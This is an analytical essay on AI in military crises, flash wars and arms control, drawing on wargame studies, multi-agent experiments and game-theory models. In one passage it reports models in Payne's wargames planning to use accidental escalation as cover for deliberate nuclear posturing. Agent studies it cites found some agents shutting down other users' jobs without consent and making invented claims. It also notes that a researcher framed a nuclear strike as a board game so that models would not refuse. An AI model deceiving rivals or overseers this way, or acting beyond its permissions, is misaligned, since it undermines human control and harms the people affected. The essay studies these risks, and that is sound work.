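GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in scenarios with a deadline, meaning a fixed final turn. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. The deadline limited only the number of turns, and the models went through the same three stages of written reasoning on the last turn as on the first, so these results aren't evidence about speed. A player who was losing on the final turn also had nothing left to lose, because nothing after that turn counted. Payne acknowledges that the games with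 deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects.

In Chupilkin's experiment, the urgency of a closing window of opportunity rarely changed GPT-4o mini's answer, though it had more influence on some stronger models. The most likely explanation is that certain defeat contributed more than time pressure to the escalation in Payne's games.

To simulate accidental escalation, Payne's game also occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. This happened in 86 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of an accident. In one case, the accident replaced GPT-5.2's choice of a final nuclear warning. In the other, GPT-5.2 had already ordered a large nuclear campaign, so the accident made a nuclear war total but did not start it. In the third case, Gemini chose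 all-out nuclear war deliberately.

A model that had an accident did not always set out to explain it. Claude reasoned in one game that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was reckless. A real government might also be tempted to exploit an accident, which is a problem for any plan that relies on the owner of a faulty machine to explain what happened. Payne ran no matching games in which the rival learned the truth, so it is unknown how much escalation an honest explanation would have prevented.

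### How much of the escalation came from the game?

The alarming figure of nuclear use in 95 per cent of games partly reflects how use was counted. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions about what a state should do. It used 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with variations in country and wording. Each question was asked five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. No model chose actual use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers.

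Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. A small risk per decision becomes a large one over a long crisis. But repeated decisions alone don't account for the full 95 per cent, so something about the scenarios, the models or the contest itself must explain the rest.

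In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that escalation comes from the goals that designers give the AI players. They had AI players act for two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players set their own agendas and found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were launched.

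League and Dawson had only a few runs of each version, and they say they don't know the cause. Their players could write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu, and that difference might matter as much as the goals. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the goals and the menu separately. That experiment would be cheap, and somebody should run it before anyone treats the 95 per cent figure as a fact about language models. Even if League and Dawson are right, the danger remains, because real governments do give their forces objectives.

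Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons and a launch guaranteed victory. The instructions stressed winning and did not mention civilians. Each model answered 30 times in each language and situation. When its side was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to do all its analysis in English raised the English figure from 40 to 93 per cent, although this instruction added no information about the crisis. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

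Touchent designed the scenario so that launching would win, which means the high rates are not forecasts. He also presented it as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The swings are still a serious problem for anyone relying on such advice. Jensen and colleagues put each escalation prompt to a model five times, reshuffling the options each time, and it gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the prompts. A commander who asked once would not know whether asking again would produce different advice.

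Critics often object that players in these games have nothing at stake. This is a good objection to games with people, who might be much more cautious if real cities were at risk. It's weaker for language models, because a model advising a real commander would have nothing at stake either. But simulations with only models leave out the commander, who would have something at stake. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China game without nuclear options and, as Jensen and colleagues summarise it, found that the models' responses could be more aggressive. It would be more useful to compare experts working alone with experts advised by a model, since governments are likely to use models as advisers.

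### When agents meet outside war

Civilian experiments don't rely on invented nuclear crises, and they test whether systems that work well separately can behave badly together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups of AI agents, each acting for a different user, with a single agent acting for everybody. The users had to share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The comparison covered 77 scenarios and up to five models, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement per scenario.

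Separate agents did worse than a single agent in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30 per cent with messaging and 7 per cent without it. But in the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could already read shared patient notes. A communication channel between machines therefore doesn't guarantee better coordination.

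These groups often failed by doing too little. As the number of GPT-5.6-sol agents sharing a budget rose from four to sixteen, the proportion that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 per cent, which is nearly the opposite of a flash war. GPT and Qwen agents also showed some aggression, shutting down or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Paliskara and colleagues describe stalling, interference and invented claims, but no cycle of growing retaliation. Their agents had mild conflicts of interest and no weapons, so the lack of escalation is only weak reassurance.

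Agents on the same side can also let a danger pass because each has a narrow job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent, or a team of a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model, to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety target and a cost target that no program could meet at once. Over about 30 runs of each arrangement, the teams' software caught fewer cases than the single agents' software. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but only 1 and 5 points for two weaker models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

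Testing one agent would not have predicted any of this, which supports the third step of the flash-war argument. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to fix any part of the system. A navy could do that within its own fleet, but two rival navies would first have to agree on someone who could overrule them both.

Identical machines create a further difficulty because they tend to make the same choice at the same moment. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between two services. A group could finish all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to one and two to the other. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to the first service, and the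 other seven sent at most two requests there. No group finished more than six jobs. When the researchers distributed the same numbers so that each agent in a group saw a different one, the total going to each service hardly changed, but nine groups finished all eight jobs.

The earlier estimate of a false alarm every 28 hours assumed that 100 drones make their mistakes independently. If the drones run the same software and see the same glint of sunlight, false alarms might be rarer, but the whole swarm could react at once. The other side would find that harder to dismiss as a fault.

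### What has anyone tested about speed and opacity?

Of these studies, only RAND's game deals directly with the speed of automated forces. Payne's deadlines and Chupilkin's closing window test urgency instead. Lin-Greenberg's teams all had half an hour, so that game could not compare the effects of different time limits.

The games provide a little more evidence on opacity. In Payne's, the other side couldn't tell that accidents were accidents, and Schneider's players had a weapon whose effects they couldn't predict, but neither result shows how much better a readable system would have done. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* came closer. Its crisis games, held in early 2023, randomly varied what experienced players knew about a rival's AI. But they tested uncertainty about what the AI could do, while an admiral whose ship is under fire also needs to know whether anyone ordered the shot. Paliskara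 and colleagues varied whether agents could message one another, with mixed results, but did not vary whether they could read one another's reasons.

The other studies do not test speed or opacity. The experiments by Rivera, Elbaum and Panter, Jensen, Touchent, and League and Dawson examine what models choose when they have time to answer. The experiments with Srinivasan's teams and the groups of nine examine coordination.

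Researchers could test the effects of speed and readability directly by letting two simulated fleets respond to each other. They would vary the fleets' reaction times and whether each fleet can tell if the other's actions were ordered or caused by a malfunction. They could then measure the feedback gain and how far the fighting spreads before a human player stops it. The test wouldn't need a nuclear crisis or a language model, and a navy could begin by running its own software against a copy of itself.

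## Do rivals share an interest in slower systems?

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that enemies can share an interest in how they arm themselves. Arms Control Wonk (2019) quotes their view that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". They thought both sides could work to avoid a war that neither wants, reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limit the violence if war comes.

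Schelling and Halperin's claim that the superpowers had common interests even in military policy was bolder than it now sounds, as the political scientist Robert Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. Even committed cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things, but most people thought the conflict was sharpest in military policy. The claim depends on a point Schelling made in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960). Both countries could suffer losses, he wrote, so a Russian gain was not necessarily an American loss, and the two had scope to cooperate.

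They worried most about a crisis in which each side feels pressed to strike first, which Schelling called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". The argument about flash wars is similar, with fast software in place of vulnerable missiles. If a fight that nobody ordered would cost both navies boats and sailors, both would be better off having their boats wait for a person's approval before shooting. But each navy controls only its own boats, and it may prefer fast ones whatever the other does.

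### Why each side might speed up anyway

Robert Work's question about rivals whose machines decide faster "even if they're bad" is difficult because a bad decision does much less harm in some situations than in others. Suppose an officer takes a minute to choose a target and is right 95 per cent of the time, while a machine takes two seconds and is right 60 per cent of the time. In that minute, the machine makes 30 choices and gets 18 right. The machine may well win in the middle of a battle, but its 12 wrong choices could start a war in a tense standoff.

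In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) said that only people should decide when to use lethal force, but that forces attacked at machine speed needed machines to protect them. Three months later he conceded that American restraint might not last. Altmann and Sauer quote him as saying that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines and would then have to decide how to compete.

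Work expected authoritarian governments to be that competitor, because he thought they saw their own people as the weak link. His evidence was that the Soviet Union had planned to fully automate its system for finding and striking targets. Michael Horowitz is more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Autocrats like to keep control of force in a few hands, which is a reason not to delegate it to software. But they also fear disloyal soldiers, and machines could replace some of them.

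This is plausible, but planning around it is risky. If American officials assume that China will automate, and they prepare to match it, Chinese officials will see the preparations and have more reason to automate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the same point about the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. The belief that a race is inevitable can help cause one, because a country that races changes what its rivals think they have to do.

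Haste also tends to reduce testing. In a 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre say that the pressure to skip tests has historically been greatest just before and during wars. Competition may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. Horowitz and Scharre thought at the time of their report that military AI looked more like the routine adoption of a new technology than an arms race. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which sets a 30-day target for deploying new models, looks much more like a race.

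### Three games with the same best outcome

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how two rivals can both prefer slow systems and still end up with fast ones. Each side chooses either slow systems, which wait for a person before starting or widening a fight, or fast ones, which don't.

- If both are slow, each scores 0.
- If only one is fast, it scores *v* − *qC* and the slow side scores −*L* − *qC*.
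- If both are fast, each scores −*pC*.

Here *v* is the gain from being faster, *L* is the loss from being slower and *C* is the harm from an unintended war. The probability of such a war is *q* if only one side is fast and *p* if both are. When both are fast, neither gains or loses from relative speed, so only the risk of war remains. Normally *p* is larger than *q*, because two fast systems can amplify each other's actions, as in the earlier feedback example.

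If *v* and *L* are both 10 and *C* is 1,000, an unintended war is 100 times as bad as being the slower side. With these values, small changes in the two probabilities produce three different games.

| Game | *q* | *p* | Fast against slow | Slow against fast | Both fast | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5% | 1.2% | 5 | −15 | −12 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 1.1% | 1.8% | −1 | −21 | −18 | 0 |
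| Chicken | 0.5% | 3% | 5 | −15 | −30 | 0 |

In every row, both sides do better if both are slow than if both are fast. In that sense they share an interest in slower systems, but each game needs a different remedy.

**Prisoner's dilemma.** If the rival is slow, going fast scores 5 instead of 0. If the rival is fast, going fast scores −12 instead of −15. Both sides therefore go fast and score −12, although both would score 0 if they stayed slow. A promise to stay slow won't hold, because either side gains 5 by breaking it. The remedy is to enforce the promise with a penalty worth more than 5.

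The rival can impose that penalty by speeding up in return. Suppose the two sides face the same choice every year and each notices cheating within a year. A side that cheats gains 5 in the first year and loses 12 in every later one. Staying slow is then the better choice if each side sees at least a 29 per cent chance that the contest will continue for another year. If cheating goes unnoticed for five years, the cheating side gains 25 before losing anything, so the agreement depends on each side being able to detect cheating quickly.

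The **stag hunt** is named after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Here neither side gains by going fast against a slow rival, since that scores −1 instead of 0. But a side that stays slow while its rival goes fast scores −21 instead of −18, so each might speed up out of fear that the other will. The remedy is assurance. With these numbers, staying slow is the better choice for a side that is more than 75 per cent confident its rival will do the same. Good evidence could be enough to create that confidence, without any penalty for going fast.

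In the game of **Chicken**, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Here, each side would like to be the only fast one, but if its rival is certain to be fast, it does better to stay slow and score −15 than to speed up and score −30. Both might speed up at once, each expecting the other to give way. To avoid this, they could agree on who yields. For example, each navy could run fast boats near its own coast and slow ones near the other's. Each would score 5 in one place and −15 in the other, an average of −5, and neither could gain by breaking the rule in either place. Such a rule would be hardest to agree on around disputed islands, because both countries claim the waters.

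A threat to answer speed with speed is also less convincing in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. Carrying it out raises a government's score from −15 to −12 in the prisoner's dilemma but lowers it from −15 to −30 in chicken, so the rival may not believe the threat. Enforcement would have to rely on something else, such as economic sanctions.

Two thresholds determine which game the rivals are in. Against a slow rival, staying slow is better if *q* is greater than *v*/*C*, which is 1 per cent here. Against a fast rival, it is better if *p* − *q* is greater than *L*/*C*, which is also 1 per cent. If both conditions hold, each side does better by staying slow whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement.

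The stag hunt is the easiest of the three games to solve, but the argument about flash wars gives little reason to expect one. In that argument, the danger comes from two automated forces reacting to each other, as in the swarm scenario of Altmann and Sauer. If that is right, *q* is small compared with *p*, and the rivals are probably in a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken. They are in a stag hunt only if much of the risk comes from one side's fast systems acting alone, for instance by mistaking a patrol aircraft for a missile. The Patriot cases show that such errors can happen, but governments shouldn't assume that reassurance will be enough.

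### How secure each side's nuclear weapons are

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz argues that the more confident a nuclear state is in this ability, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. A confident state can act more slowly because its rival can't disarm it.

In the game, confidence on both sides reduces *v* as well as *L*, since a fast attacker has less to gain if the victim can still retaliate. If *v* and *L* both fall from 10 to 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, going fast against a slow rival scores −1. Staying slow against a fast rival scores −9, which is better than the −12 for going fast too. Each side then does better by staying slow, whatever the other does.

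Horowitz suggests that this may be one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's, relies more on nuclear weapons, and has shown more interest in carrying them on uncrewed submarines and bombers. North Korea or Pakistan might be similarly tempted. Horowitz presents this as a prediction to be tested against evidence in the coming years. If he is right, the states most likely to automate dangerously are also the least likely to sign an agreement against it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise expect automated nuclear decisions to appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

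The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is the usual precedent. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. A false detection could have been disastrous. But a system that guarantees retaliation after an attack also gives leaders less reason to launch on warning alone, so this kind of automation could slow the most important decision, which is whether to launch.

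A state may therefore benefit from leaving its rival's nuclear weapons secure. Jervis says this follows from the logic of crisis stability, although early writers on arms control rarely said that the United States would be better off if Soviet missiles were hard to destroy. AI could make nuclear weapons easier to find. Drones might track mobile missile launchers, and networks of sensors might follow submarines through narrow stretches of sea.

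Horowitz doubts that this will work well enough to make a first strike attractive. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour is 13 kilometres away by the time a missile with a 20-minute flight arrives. An attacker would also have to follow every launcher at once while the other side tried to hide them. These are good reasons for an attacker to hesitate, but they may not reassure the defender. As Rendall and colleagues point out, even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

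### When one side has better machines

The game assumes that two fast forces cancel each other out. Suppose instead that one side has better software, which gives it an advantage worth 30 against a slow rival and 15 against a fast one. If the risks are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, the leader scores 3 when both are fast, which is better than the 0 it would get from mutual restraint. The follower scores −27, and would do even worse by staying slow. The rivals no longer share an interest in slower systems, because only the follower would want an agreement.

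It is also hard to know who is ahead. According to Breaking Defense (2017), Work said that analysts could guess at a new Russian tank's capabilities by watching it on parade, but that the true nature of an adversary's AI would become clear only in battle. Two governments could each believe that they had the better software and expect to score 3 from a race. If their software were equally good, both would score −12.

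The country in the lead might still accept limits if it expected to lose its advantage soon. Altmann and Sauer think that even sophisticated autonomous weapons are unlikely to give a lasting technological edge, because autonomy depends largely on software, which rivals can copy or steal. A government that expects to lose its lead within three years has a reason to negotiate while it still has something to offer. But governments often overestimate how long their lead will last, so I would not count on them to negotiate for this reason.

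### What leaders believe about accidents

Governments act on the risks they perceive, which may differ from the real ones. In the game, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ by only 0.6 percentage points in each probability. Leaders who underestimate both risks by that much will race, even though each side would have held back if assured that the other would too.

Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, since it would take about 300 crises without an accidental war to rule out even a 1 per cent chance per crisis with 95 per cent confidence. Leaders will therefore rely on their general view of technology and history. Horowitz notes that people who think luck prevented an accidental nuclear war will see AI as riskier than people who credit careful planning. He also expects overconfidence to be most common with new technology. If he is right, governments will see the least need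 for restraint when their systems are new and least reliable.

Sceptics may be right that the danger is small. Jervis finds it hard to name a war that was inadvertent in the strict sense that both sides, immediately after it began, would have preferred to return to the situation before it. If the chance of an unintended war with two fast forces were only 0.01 per cent, each side in the game would lose just 0.1 by racing. The two sides would still share an interest in slower systems, but it would hardly be worth a difficult negotiation. The case for an agreement therefore depends on how likely a flash war is, which can't be determined from the game.

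### Why a crisis makes restraint harder

A fight seems more likely in a crisis, so speed seems more valuable. If *v* and *L* double in the stag hunt while the accident risks stay the same, going fast against a slow rival scores 9 instead of −1. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances that were enough in peacetime no longer work.

A crisis also makes accidents more likely. If the risks doubled as well, every score would double and the game would still be a stag hunt. But leaders will probably notice the growing value of speed before the growing risk, because they can see enemy ships gathering but can't see a fault in their own software until it causes trouble. The threat of future retaliation also weakens, because a government that expects war next week has little reason to care what its rival will do next year.

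Rivals should therefore agree on limits before a crisis and build them into their systems early. Horowitz says that an agreement to share information about incidents with autonomous systems would work best in peacetime. Even so, restraint can survive a violent clash. In 2020, Chinese and Indian troops fought along their disputed Himalayan border but generally avoided using firearms, consistent with agreements from 1996 and 2005. In the CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre say that these norms probably reduced the death toll, although the agreements did not prevent the fighting. Similar restraint would be harder to verify in autonomous systems, because a navy can't see whether the other side's software is waiting for a person's approval the way soldiers on that border could see whether the other side was carrying guns.

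### Could slower systems make leaders reckless?

Some strategists see a benefit in some danger. Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government puts pressure on its rival by starting something that neither can fully control. During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer ordered the downing of an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. Jervis says this convinced President Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to continue. If leaders thought confrontations were safe, they might start more of them.

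Schelling and Halperin wrote that agreements that made local wars less likely to spread might make them more likely to start, though they thought this could be worth accepting. A government might even want fast systems because they are frightening, just as players in RAND's war game changed autonomy settings to show resolve.

The danger of unwanted escalation can deter leaders, which is a reason not to expect governments to remove every risk but a weak reason to keep fast systems. Jervis doubts that arms control could bring this danger close to zero, so leaders would still have some reason for caution. Danger also deters only leaders who know about it, so an undiscovered software fault makes war more likely without making anyone more careful.

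### Which decisions could wait for a person?

Rivals don't have to slow every system down. A sea-skimming missile that travels at 300 metres a second and appears over the horizon 30 kilometres away will hit a ship in 100 seconds. If an officer takes a minute to approve a response, the ship has 40 seconds left to destroy the missile. At three times that speed, the missile hits before the officer has decided. No navy will or should accept a rule that slows its defences so much that it loses ships.

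This kind of point defence also adds little to the danger of a spiral, because it doesn't strike the attacker's launchers. In his 2015 remarks, Work gave the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli system that calculates where incoming rockets will land and doesn't fire at those heading for empty ground. Navies can reduce the risk of mistakes like the Patriot's by using the automatic mode only when an attack is likely and restricting the targets the system may engage.

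Speed is worth less in decisions to start or widen a war, and a mistake does far more harm. Before a navy bombs an airfield, sends its boats into new waters or attacks a command network, it can usually spend several minutes consulting a person without losing much. If *v* and *L* are only 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by staying slow, whatever the other does.

The same is true of nuclear launches, for which *C* is much higher. If *C* is 10,000 instead of 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma, staying slow is again the better choice in every case. This may help explain why the United States committed in 2022 to keeping a person involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, without waiting for Russia or China to do the same.

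Work argued that people are too slow to fight off a determined cyberattack. But software can block an intruder or disconnect a computer without attacking anyone else's network, so a government could automate those steps and still require a person to approve any counterattack.

Return fire is the hardest case. If one patrol boat shoots at another, the second boat may have to destroy its attacker to survive, but doing so could trigger an attack by the other fleet. Less is lost by waiting when the boats have no crews. Altmann and Sauer report the argument that machines could delay returning fire because they have no instinct for self-preservation. A navy could accept the loss of one or two boats while an officer worked out what had happened. It could also let a boat defend itself but bar the rest of the fleet from firing just because that boat raised an alarm, so that a steering fault would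 not lead to a battle.

A navy is less likely to accept such losses if the boats are most of its force in the area, or if they protect a crewed ship. Altmann and Sauer think that no state able to build swarms is likely to accept limits on encounters between them, because the limits would sacrifice too much military capability. That is probably true of a general ban on fast return fire. A rule that lets each boat defend itself, but requires a person's approval before other boats join in, would sacrifice much less capability.

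## Do rivals share an interest in being readable to each other?

A navy that programs its boats to wait for a person's approval before joining a fight benefits more from that rule if its rival knows about it. But slowing a system down is a separate choice from making it readable, since a slow system can be secret and a fast one can follow a rule that everybody understands. A sea mine, for example, explodes when any ship touches it.

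Each side would usually like to read the other's systems and hide its own. Suppose a government gains 6 points from reading its rival's systems and loses 4 from having its own read. If both open up, each gains 2. But if only one opens up, it loses 4 and the other gains 6, so both stay closed, as in the prisoner's dilemma. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), American officials in the Cold War thought their open society already gave the Soviet Union this kind of advantage, so they favoured inspections, which Moscow resisted.

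A government can reveal some facts without losing anything, though. If its boat's steering fails and a rival mistakes the swerve for an attack, both governments suffer. The boat's government therefore gains from making such failures clear to the rival, even if the rival reveals nothing in return. Whether a government benefits from revealing a particular fact depends on whether the rival's ignorance of it protects or endangers that government.

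### What a government gains from being read

The most direct gain from being readable is that rivals mistake fewer accidents for attacks. An explanation offered after a shooting is hard to believe, but a rule published in peacetime gives the rival something to compare the shooting with. If a navy has announced that its boats never fire first, and they have followed that rule through 500 encounters, a sudden first shot looks more like a malfunction. The record doesn't prove that it was one, because a government planning an attack could build up a harmless record on purpose.

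A published rule and a long record can also reassure a rival that is deciding whether to speed up its own forces. In the stag hunt described earlier, each side needed to be more than 75 per cent confident that the other would stay slow. A government that cannot see its rival's systems at all has little basis for that confidence.

Governments also tend to plan for the worst when they can't see what a rival has. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that a perceived technological imbalance can make states feel less secure. Fear of being left behind may then push a nuclear-armed state to automate more or to adopt launch on warning. Both sides would be safer if a rival whose AI is weaker than feared could show this, but that rival may prefer to hide its weakness. If a rival's AI is as strong as feared, showing it will only confirm the fear.

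### Baiting a predictable system

In a game of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player benefits from being unpredictable. Randomness protects the player from an opponent who looks for "tell-tale regularities of behavior" (Schelling, 1959, *Randomization of threats and promises*). Suppose a patrol boat can guard only one of two channels each night. If it always guards the northern one, a smuggler can take the southern one and get through every time. If the captain chooses by tossing a coin, the smuggler gets through only half the time, even if he knows about the coin.

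A published rule can create the same weakness. If a navy's boats jam anything faster than 30 knots, a rival could send in a cheap drone at 31 knots, record the jamming signal and build a radar that resists it. Submarines had a similar problem in the First World War. By law, they were supposed to provide for a merchant crew's safety before sinking the ship, which meant surfacing. Britain disguised armed ships as harmless freighters to attack submarines that surfaced. In their 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre cite submarine warfare as a case in which the rules did not survive because the incentive to break them was too strong.

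But both navies lose if their boats start a war, so their interests in a standoff aren't entirely opposed. A rival can also exploit some rules only by doing what the side that set them wants. If it approaches at 29 knots to avoid the jamming, it has slowed down, which was the purpose of the rule. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a "shoot-second" posture, in which autonomous systems fire only after someone fires on them. A rival that knows this can avoid a fight by holding its fire.

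That posture does let the rival shoot first, and a third party could fake an attack to make the boats fire. A navy would need enough boats to absorb a loss. But predictability is a reasonable policy in a standoff, though a poor one in a war, because the navy could publish the conditions under which its boats use force and still hide where they patrol and how they fight once a battle starts.

### The transparency-security trade-off

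Disclosure can also show a rival how to defeat the force being disclosed. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is rare. Rivals could often reach the same balance of power by agreement and save the cost of the weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of cheating, but an honest state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Inspectors with that much access, however, may also learn how to win a war against that state.

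In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** the monitor must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating doesn't pay.
- **Security:** the monitor must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or arm to exploit what it has learned, than keep the deal.

If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, the transparency requirement is

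[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects one that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying to get it. The right-hand side is a cheat's expected gain, and the left-hand side is its expected loss, because the monitor withdraws the reward if it detects the attempt or if the attempt succeeds and the weapon appears.

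Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. For a weapon that is slow to build, with λ at 0.1, the monitor needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. For a quick one, with λ at 0.2, it needs at least 88 per cent. If spies and satellites provide a 40 per cent chance, the two states can limit the slow weapon without inspections, in what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. For the quick weapon they need an open deal, with inspections. But if monitoring above 70 per cent would reveal enough to make an attack tempting, no level of inspection meets both requirements, and there is no deal. Without this trade-off, the states could deter cheating, however tempting, by adding more inspectors.

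The great powers' arms negotiations between the world wars fit this pattern. The powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain refused, partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were. France was relying on a British guarantee against German attack, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

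Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that concealed the weapons work. That office also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this inference contributed to the 2003 invasion.

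Coe and Vaynman chose which cases to study, so we can't tell from those cases how often the trade-off prevents a deal. But the arms races they cover account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem matters even if it is less common elsewhere.

Military software looks like a hard case on both counts. Its owner can change it quickly, which raises λ, and the computer that holds a boat's firing rule probably also holds its target-recognition network. Better monitoring technology may not help, because AI and small satellites can also make espionage more effective, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out.

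However, the trade-off depends on what a rival needs to see. The superpowers eased it in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by using a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Some facts can be checked without inspection. Horowitz and Scharre note that outsiders can observe how an autonomous boat behaves even if they can't see its code. A rule about outward behaviour could therefore work as a closed deal, because each navy could check the other with its own radar.

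### Helping a rival test its software

If untested software could start a war, a government has some reason to help its rival test more thoroughly. But Horowitz and Scharre point out that better testing would also make the rival's weapons more effective. An autonomous boat that no longer mistakes fishing vessels for warships is less likely to cause an incident, but it also wastes less ammunition in battle.

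Whether a government should help a rival test its military AI depends on whether unintended or deliberate war is the greater danger. Suppose that sharing test methods would cut the yearly chance of an unintended war from 1.2 to 0.8 per cent. If such a war would do the government 1,000 units of harm, sharing prevents an expected 4 units a year. If the rival's better software would do the government 30 more units of harm in a deliberate war, sharing is worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of a deliberate war is below about 13 per cent. A government that expects to be attacked soon should keep its methods to itself.

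Horowitz and Scharre suggest sharing how the testing process works while withholding technical details. Similarly, the United States encourages other countries to conduct legal reviews of new weapons but doesn't publish its own. General advice of this kind probably won't help or hurt much, because militaries already want their weapons to work. Measures that add safety without adding fighting power are better candidates for sharing. One example is a switch that disarms a boat after an hour without contact, though a navy that expects jamming may not want it.

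### Does uncertainty deter?

Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" might seem to favour systems that nobody can read. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives the example of a person in a rowing boat who threatens to drown both occupants unless the other one rows. The other person won't believe the threat, but may start rowing if the first person rocks the boat.

Schelling's ideal version is a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, with a fixed chance of setting off total war, until the other side gives in. At 1 per cent a day, the cumulative risk reaches 26 per cent after 30 days. He specifies that the odds are "known to the Russians" and that the owner demonstrates that it can't stop the box.

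So the rival understands the mechanism, even though the outcome is uncertain. A hidden software fault, by contrast, deters nobody because the rival doesn't know about it. Governments do sometimes deter by being vague, as the United States does about whether it would fight for Taiwan. But that vagueness is about a political decision, and Washington could keep it while making clear that a person would make the decision.

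### Perimeter, the secret deterrent

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, revealed it after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, it worked like this:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocks the missiles. This switches the system on.
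2. Equipment there watches for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the general staff.
3. If it detects both, it composes a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. The rockets launch themselves. During a 30-minute flight over the missile fields, they broadcast the order to nuclear missiles, which fire without any action by their crews.

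Soviet forces tested the system on 13 November 1984. A rocket launched from Kapustin Yar relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew towards Kamchatka.

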